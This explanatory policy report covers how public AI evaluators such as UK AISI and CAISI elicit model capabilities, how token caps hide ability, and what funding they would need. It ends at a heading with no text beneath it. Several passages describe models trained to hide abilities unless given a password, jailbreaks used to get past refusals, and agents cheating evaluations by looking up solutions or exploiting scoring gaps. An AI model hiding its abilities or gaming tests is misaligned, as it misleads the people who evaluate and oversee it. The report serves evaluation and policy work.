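# Resourcing public AI evaluators to keep pace with developers' own testing

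## What eliciting a capability means, and who does it

Public evaluators are government bodies that test advanced AI models, chiefly to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers, the companies that build the models, run similar tests. A model's score depends partly on the tester, because a model does better with good tools, more computing power and more tries. Public evaluators often have less money, computing power, time and access than developers, so their tests can understate what a model can do.

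A case from 2026 shows the effect on a small scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its model V4 Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software faults for a model to repair. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), ran the same model on the same benchmark that April and got 74% (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats the result for comparison as 73.6%, plus or minus 2.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

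CAISI had the access it needed to test V4 Pro, because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and CAISI ran the whole model on its own servers. But the two tested it differently. DeepSeek gave the model a command line and a file editor, up to 500 steps, and room for 512,000 tokens (word fragments) of working history. CAISI used a simple general-purpose agent and stopped each attempt at 500,000 "weighted" tokens. A token the model writes counts in full, a token of new input counts 23%, and all input, including the history the model re-reads at every step, counts a further 2%. A run that used DeepSeek's whole allowance, with the history growing evenly over 500 steps, would read about 128 million tokens. That reading alone would count as about 2.6 million weighted tokens, five times CAISI's cap. Most repairs presumably finish far short of this, and CAISI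 says only that differences in system prompt, agent software and token budget are the "likely" reason its scores on this benchmark are low.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that needs no agent or long run, CAISI got 90% and DeepSeek got 90.1%. The model was therefore running properly, and the discrepancy appeared on tests where the result depends more on the tester's set-up. CAISI used a modest set-up because it holds budget and software constant across models to make their scores comparable. Its headline finding, that V4 Pro trails the best US models by about eight months, is based on a different mix of benchmarks, some of them non-public, and is not evidence of the same effect.

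A shortfall of six or seven points on a software repair test matters little to public safety, but a similar shortfall on a test of attack skills could make a model that exceeds a danger threshold appear to fall below it.

A capability is something a model can do with the best methods a user could apply, even if it doesn't do it when simply asked. Elicitation is getting a model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what one tester can get a model to do and what a better-equipped party can get the same model to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the idea to several evaluation groups, including Apollo Research, which in 2024 described an "evals gap" in which models that fail a bare test often pass once they have tools and better supporting software. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models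 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### Ways of raising a score

The cheapest way to elicit a capability is to prompt the model better. A tester can tell the model to plan before it acts or to split a task into parts, and can adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on competition mathematics, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai. The prompt simply told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. Prompting takes little besides staff time, but it helps to have the developer's knowledge of the model.

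Next, the tester gives the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the output. The tester needs sandboxes (sealed-off computers where a model can run commands without harming anything) and engineers to keep them working. Developers have many sandboxes because they train models in them. DeepSeek describes a single cluster that manages hundreds of thousands at once.

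A harness (many researchers say "scaffold") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. CAISI used one of the simplest kinds, a ReAct agent, in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. More elaborate harnesses have several copies of a model criticise one another's work, or help the model recover from errors. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw, buffer overflows. When Project Naptime put the same model in a new harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

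That case is extreme and old. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best outside harnesses with a minimal one on software engineering tasks. The best harnesses' advantage in average success rate peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, and later results showed signs of convergence. AISI could not tell whether harnesses had come to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference. Building a good harness takes skilled engineers, and AISI finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so some of the work has to be redone each time.

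A tester can also let the model work for longer by raising its token budget, the most text, counted in tokens, that it may read and write during one attempt. A model can hold only so much history at once, so long runs need compaction, a tool that condenses earlier work so that the model can carry on. UK AISI has run cyber tests with 50 million tokens and found substantial gains over the usual budgets. Long runs take computing power and calendar time. At DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro, 100 million tokens cost at most $348, if the model wrote them all, and much less if most are re-read history. One run is affordable, but the bill grows when a tester runs dozens of tasks, with ten attempts at each, on several models for comparison, some of them more expensive than DeepSeek's.

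Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who tries once has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and a tester who tries ten times still has about a 35% chance of seeing none.

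Which result to report depends on the question. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance, which takes a large sample to measure, from the best an agent can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. Best-case performance is the better guide to which capabilities may soon become common. Measuring it may require a person to step in when a website blocks the agent or a server crashes, which is practical for a handful of tasks but not for hundreds.

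Extra training on the task, or fine-tuning, goes further because it changes the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back. In a code-writing experiment, prompting failed to recover an ability that a protective technique had suppressed, and only fine-tuning worked. To fine-tune a model, a tester needs examples of the task done well, staff who can train models, and either the weights or a service through which the developer allows retraining. The method is also limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, nobody can supply training examples of a skill that no human has.

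Last, a tester can remove refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as an inability. An outsider can search for jailbreaks, inputs that get past the refusal, but this takes expert time and may fail. A developer can instead provide a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested several US models with their system-level safeguards, the protections around the model, switched off, but left the models' trained refusals in place. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, though CAISI did not test such versions either. For a closed model, only the developer can switch off the safeguards or provide a helpful-only version.

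Time limits all of these methods. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year of testing, outlined three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and give low confidence that they have found the most a model can do. Tests with hand-made elicitation take one to two weeks. In-depth work with outside experts, and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. AISI called this an ideal it was still working toward, and did not know how often a quick test would miss something a longer one would catch.

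### Why a test yields a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can do so, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt or tool or allowed enough time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has brought out the best a model can do.

A little notation makes the logic plain. Let s(m) be the score a model gets under method m, where a method is a complete set-up of prompt, tools, harness, budget and training. The model's capability C is the highest s(m) over all the methods anyone could use. A tester tries a limited set of methods, T, and finds the best score among them:

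max s(m) for m in T ≤ C

Adding a method to T can raise the left-hand side of the inequality but cannot lower it. If a developer has a larger set, D, that contains everything in T, the elicitation gap is the best score in D minus the best score in T. The inequality gives only the direction of the error, so somebody has to try the better methods to learn its size.

Testers can get a partial indication of whether a score understates a model's capability by plotting a capability curve, which shows the score against the computing power allowed. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, UK AISI treats the score as a lower bound. A flat curve suggests that more computing power wouldn't help, but a different harness might still raise the whole curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger compute budgets and repeated submissions within one simple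 harness, and still calls its results a conservative lower bound.

Success is also imperfect evidence of ability, because models sometimes cheat. CAISI found agents searching the internet for published solutions and exploiting gaps in the automatic scoring. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs showed a success that came from cheating, too few to change the overall result. Testers can inadvertently inflate results by tuning a harness on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Even a genuine success shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. The network that Kimi K3 broke into had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through.

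How much a failure to elicit a capability proves depends on the effort behind it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators need to be better at eliciting capabilities than the people who might abuse the model, but need not find everything it could ever do. If a well-staffed team with fine-tuning and a helpful-only model cannot get a dangerous result, an amateur using a chat interface probably cannot either. That reasoning is weaker for a hostile state with money and specialists, and it fails if the weights leak, because the attackers then have the evaluators' advantages. The standard is higher still for a model that might act against its operators' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit.

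Public evaluators know that their figures are bounds of this kind. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI warns that it may underestimate the upper limit of capabilities because it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not maximize computing power during tests, and does not always build a custom harness.

### The public evaluators

The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. In its first two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems, some of them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

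The US body, part of the federal standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the current administration calls AI "super intelligence". CAISSI describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It works with developers under voluntary agreements, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses the systems of rival countries. Unusually for a testing body, it must also oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome to US technology.

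The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access for that purpose, and fine a developer that refuses. The act's timetable allows it to impose those fines from August 2026. However, a right of access does not provide engineers or computing power, and the DeepSeek case shows that a tester can have the entire model and still report a lower score.

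Governments want their own test results partly because a company that tests its own product has an interest in the outcome. UK AISI adds that a state body can use security information to judge what a hostile group could do with a model, and that repeated testing keeps ministers informed about the state of the technology. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young. Governments also want to test foreign models themselves because they have little reason to trust the claims of a rival country's developers.

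People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. Some would fund public evaluators until they can test as hard as developers do. Others would have developers give evaluators access to things that are hard to buy, such as helpful-only models, fine-tuning and the company's own harness. A third group would leave most of the testing to developers and have public evaluators check how they did it. A fourth group thinks no tester will ever find the limit of a model's capabilities, so governments should treat every score as a minimum and monitor what models do in real use.

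Vehicle testing is a useful comparison because governments have for decades granted type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, based on set tests, while outsiders have measured the same vehicles on the road. Comparing the results shows how far official figures fell short of real use and what happened when regulators changed the tests, which is evidence that AI testing mostly lacks.

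## How much a capped test budget hides

The token budget is one of the easiest parts of a test to vary. The tester lets the model keep working and checks whether its score rises. Three AISI studies of this, published in March, June and July 2026, show that a cap can hide a lot of a model's ability on cyberattack tests and very little on some others.

For the March study, AISI worked with Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Each ran some of its own private hacking tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the model). Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.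 A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If s(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, B₀ is a starting budget and k is the gain per doubling, then:

s(B) = s(B₀) + k × log₂(B / B₀)

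AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 more points for 25 times the tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling (k). If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens and reaching 80% about 31 billion, though real curves may well flatten before then. While the pattern holds, a tester with ten times another's budget gets about 18 points more from the same model.

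### The June study

In June, Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which extends the work beyond hacking. They tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned after every answer whether the answer was right (or, on the medical test, how many points it had earned). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Across 398 tasks, that comes to nearly 24,000 attempts.

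A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept giving the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the budget testers commonly use with its score at a much larger one. The table gives the average gains, with both feedback conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
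|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a great deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

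The software results depend heavily on the starting point. The table starts from the most generous budgets in common use, which McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate because the leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July study, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million. It reports a rise of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. Those percentages are presumably relative, since the average gain on that exam was only 12 points over a much wider range. So most of the improvement on software comes between 1 million and 10 or 15 million tokens, and a tester capped near 1 million misses it.

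McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed two existing sets of hacking results from AISI. In the first, ten models attempted a suite of 71 short, self-contained tasks with up to 50 million tokens. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. This is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten tries.

The study counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when the test stopped. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the short tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step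 Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate study of The Last Ones and a simulated industrial control system, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get those gains.

### What a cap does to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To calculate it, AISI assigns each short hacking task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

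A model's measured time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, usually quotes the horizon at a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that was about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes at 80%.

AISI deliberately kept the 2.5-million-token cap, though it knew the cap understated what models could do. A fixed cap makes models comparable over time, and without it recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Using the capped results, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

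In July, AISI re-estimated the horizons with 50 million tokens and a different statistical fit. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate ...* that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with the cap at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million.

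With a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of the range for the smaller budget, a horizon grows about 25-fold in a year. On a trend 60% steeper, it grows about 170-fold, nearly seven times as much. That is close to the present gap between 2 hours and 14, so if both trend lines are extended backwards, they meet about a year earlier. That can't be quite right, because AISI found that older models also gained from larger budgets, but it suggests that most of the gap is recent.

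The 14-hour figure is shaky. As of May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, it got to 14 hours by extending a fitted curve beyond its data. The frontier horizon of about two hours under the 2.5-million cap is also puzzling, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models in the July comparison, had solved five of those six long tasks on every attempt under the same cap. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the model fails on some much shorter tasks.

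The direction of the effect is more certain, because another group found it independently. When Lyptus Research raised the budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

A cap doesn't lower every result equally. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any model had needed to succeed, and compared that with the time a skilled human would take. The relationship was a power law:

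tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

By this formula, an hour-long task needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures grow faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are a rough guide at best. The data also vary widely around the trend.

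A fixed token budget allows a full attempt at short tasks but runs out on long ones. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a 10-million-token cap, they would all have failed, and nobody could have told from the scores which models could have finished with more tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects. A model may do better on a given task when it spends more tokens checking its work or trying another approach. Longer tasks also take more tokens simply because they involve more work. AISI's power law mostly reflects the second effect, because it uses only the successful attempt that took the fewest tokens on each task. If a cap is too low for a task, even a model capable of doing the task will run out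 of tokens before it can finish.

The token budget is only part of what limits models, however. The horizon rose about sevenfold when the budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If the budget were the only limit, AISI's power law implies that the horizon should have risen at least 20-fold. The difference is presumably due to mistakes that models still make on long tasks and that more tokens do not fix.

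Newer models lose the most under a token cap because they can do more with extra tokens. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done and struggled to recover from errors, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often. McFadyen and colleagues compared the oldest and newest models, spanning April 2025 to April 2026, on the 71 short hacking tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach for the newest model than for the oldest, and the gains were largest on the harder tasks.

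Newer models also use fewer tokens on tasks that older models can solve, which works in the opposite direction. On the 27 hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. A cap therefore lowers newer models' scores little on such tasks, but far more on the hard tasks that only they can finish, so a budget that was generous for one year's models can be tight for the next year's. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

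### What a larger budget costs

A single long run is cheap. In the March study, AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges up to about $20 for most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

Suppose an evaluator runs AISI's 71 short hacking tasks five times each at $10 a run. That is 355 runs, or $3,550 per model. Even at $60 a run, the total would be $21,300. These figures exclude staff and the sealed-off computers that the tests run on, but token fees alone seem a poor reason to stop a test like this at 2.5 million tokens, even for an agency with a limited budget.

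Testing becomes expensive at larger token budgets. If the price per token stayed the same, a run with 1.25 billion tokens could cost up to $1,500, and 355 such runs up to about $530,000. Some tests have begun to move toward budgets of that size. By August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* put the requirement for some frontier evaluations at hundreds of millions of tokens.

AISI has responded in part by releasing optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, this saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Attempts on those benchmarks are short and cheap to repeat, however, and an evaluator that can afford only five attempts per task has fewer to save. Early stopping is also risky when success is rare, because a danger test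 may be meant to detect a model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

Irregular proposes a different measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This helps in judging misuse because it approximates what an attacker would have to pay. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and then rises again as extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the low point when choosing a budget.

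The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be too small to test the most a model can do. In the earlier illustration, success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, that is 40 million tokens per success at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger. The number of tokens per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million, where the model succeeds only about 8% of the time. An evaluator that chose that budget would report 8% for a model that can manage 30%, while an attacker with money to spare would use a larger budget.

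### Where extra tokens add little

On HealthBench Hard, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps most when a model can check its work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has nothing to check against. The test may also depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks.

Yet the same models scored 14 points higher on HealthBench, on average, when McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of several answers. Some of that gain may be luck, because another model graded the answers with considerable random error, and picking the best of several noisy grades raises the score. Still, other methods might improve a model's score even when more tokens don't.

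METR's results on software are the most direct challenge to AISI's. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used up to then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to gain from more tokens. METR's later *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon.

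The disagreement is smaller than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues also found little improvement on software repair between 16 million and 30 million tokens. METR's two results concern models from November 2025, on tasks that mostly take a human hours, not weeks. If longer tasks need more tokens, a suite with few very long tasks will show little benefit from a large budget. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild whole programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

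*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more reason to doubt the value of extra tokens in general. It finds diminishing returns, with a plateau in every release period it examines. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute in use to perform as well. A very large token budget is therefore an inefficient way to make a weak model match a strong one, and how much a cap hides depends on which model the evaluator is testing.

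AISI's results also depend on telling the model whether its answers are right, which a real user may not be able to do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the 8.3-point gain reflects generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the model's answers was correct, including ones it later abandoned. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

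In every run behind the hacking results, the model learned whether it had succeeded. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, so this is less of a problem for hacking tests than it would be elsewhere. It would be a serious problem for a test of advice on making a biological weapon, where a user might wait weeks to find out that a step had failed. The large gains on hacking tests are therefore weak evidence about what a token cap hides in biology, the other field that most worries public evaluators.

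### How to report a capped score

Readers can't judge how much a capped budget hides in most published scores, because the token limit isn't reported. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and 42 gave no limit.

AISI recommends that evaluators publish the capability curve instead of a single score, especially when the curve is still rising. They should also state the budget, the number of answers allowed and the feedback the model received. Comparisons of older and newer models should use the same wide range of budgets, because a comparison at one small budget understates the newer model's lead. AISI also wants reports to separate the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve from how reliably it solves them.

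A common alternative is to raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score. METR (2026) points out that this figure doesn't exist for a model whose score never levels off, which is what AISI found with every model on its short hacking tasks. METR also describes fixing a target score and reporting how much must be spent for a model to reach it. This suits danger thresholds well, because a government can see what an attacker would need to spend and easily adjust the figure if token prices later fall.

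AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. Until evaluators have such a figure, they can at least report how many failed attempts ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench more than a third did, even with 10 million tokens, so a larger budget might have let some of them succeed. It would have made little difference on HealthBench, where almost every attempt ended because the model kept repeating the same answer.

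## The case for funding public evaluators to match developers

A long test run costs little in token fees, but a public evaluator also has to pay the people who design the test, build the harness and read the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that has estimated what CAISSI would need, makes the fullest argument for more funding. It starts from the fact that officials know less about AI models than the companies do, because competing developers keep much of what they know secret and officials get infrequent briefings with little detail. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the White House hurriedly set up a task force. Weeks later, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP wants a government team that can "produce answers the market won't", and argues that CAISSI can't do this "with the budget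 of a small pilot project".

IFP also points out that elicitation takes a lot of staff time. Evaluators have to experiment with different harnesses, then go through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was flawed.

In Congress, the main supporter of more funding is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose bill would write CAISI into law. At a hearing in July 2026, he said the centre really needs "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Zoe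 Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also backed a larger sum.

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Twenty-six organisations, including a software trade association, made the same request in a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The letter did not name a sum.

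### What the public bodies have now

CAISI received $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. It also received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, so IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. That fiscal year ended in September, so the loan has presumably run out and CAISI is back to about $10 million a year.

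The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists this as an existing $11 million plus an increase of $16 million, with $11 million of the increase for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it measures the increase from the 2026 budget before an adjustment for inflation. The increase would create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. With it, NIST expected to publish eight test reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029.

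The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended much less, "up to $15,000,000", and told NIST to fund a new grant programme on AI chip security from the same money. CAISSI had about $15 million in 2026 without that programme, so the House figure would leave it less for testing than it had that year. Stopgap funding expires on December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and negotiators are still working on the full-year figures.

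AISI has far more funding than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which makes AISI's about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counts the loan, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, or nearly $90 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

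The EU AI Office is harder to compare because testing is only part of its job. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Commission planned to buy some of the testing expertise it needed from outside, and that year it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

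Developers spend far more than public evaluators. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of that went to training and experiments rather than tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is a poor measure of what OpenAI spends on elicitation. But if testing took only 1% of this two-year-old figure, it would still come to $50 million, five times CAISSI's entire appropriation.

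### What IFP's plans would buy

IFP priced two versions of the centre. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. The equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the centre. For each version, IFP estimated how many people each task needs and multiplied by a flat cost of about $350,000 per person. This assumes a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. IFP notes that the flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists.

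IFP then adds leadership and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. The result is the base. Contracting and grants get 10% of the base and computing gets 8%. If B is the base of the larger plan, in millions of dollars, then:

B + 0.10B + 0.08B = 84, so B ≈ 71.2

Computing therefore gets about $5.7 million. The table gives the whole plan, with the last three amounts worked out from IFP's percentages.

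| Part of the $84 million plan | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff and other overheads | about 19.2 |
| Contracting and grants | about 7.1 |
| Computing | about 5.7 |

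The first four lines total $52 million, enough for about 150 people at IFP's rate. Fewer than 40 of them would monitor AI progress and run the tests, so the plan isn't designed to match developers in every area. IFP assigns few staff to tests of general ability because it thinks companies already do those well. It concentrates on national security questions, such as weapons and hidden backdoors in foreign models. It expects other departments to help build the tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

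The number of models CAISSI could test with $5.7 million depends on the length of the test. At $1.20 per million tokens, the price of AISI's most expensive runs, the money would buy about 4.7 trillion tokens. If CAISSI ran nothing else, it could test ten models a year on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. With 10 billion tokens per attempt, it could test only one model a year.

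Short tasks don't need that many tokens, however. AISI's rough rule is that tasks need billions of tokens when they would take a person a week. Running ten such tasks, with five attempts each at 10 billion tokens per attempt, would cost CAISSI $600,000 per model. At that rate, the larger plan's computing budget for the year would cover nine models, but it also has to pay for servers to run open-weight models, for fine-tuning and for every test outside hacking. The larger plan would therefore probably cover a small set of very long tasks on the most important models, but not a full capability curve for each new release. The limited plan leaves about $1.8 million for computing, enough to test three models on the same ten tasks.

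The administration's own request may fund computing at least as generously. It has no separate line for computing, but $5.9 million of the $16 million increase is for equipment, outside services and communications, and some of that is presumably for computing.

IFP could move $7 million from staff to computing, which would more than double the computing budget but eliminate about 20 posts. This would probably not improve the tests, because the centre needs people to adapt its harnesses to each new model, and extra tokens do little to help a model with bad tools.

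A weaker part of the plan is its assumption that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work after the first wave. AISI's hacking tests have become outdated much faster. By May 2026, one model was solving nearly all of the longest ones on every attempt. If CAISSI has to keep building harder tests, the $24.6 million for developing them will not fall as IFP expects.

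### Ways to pay

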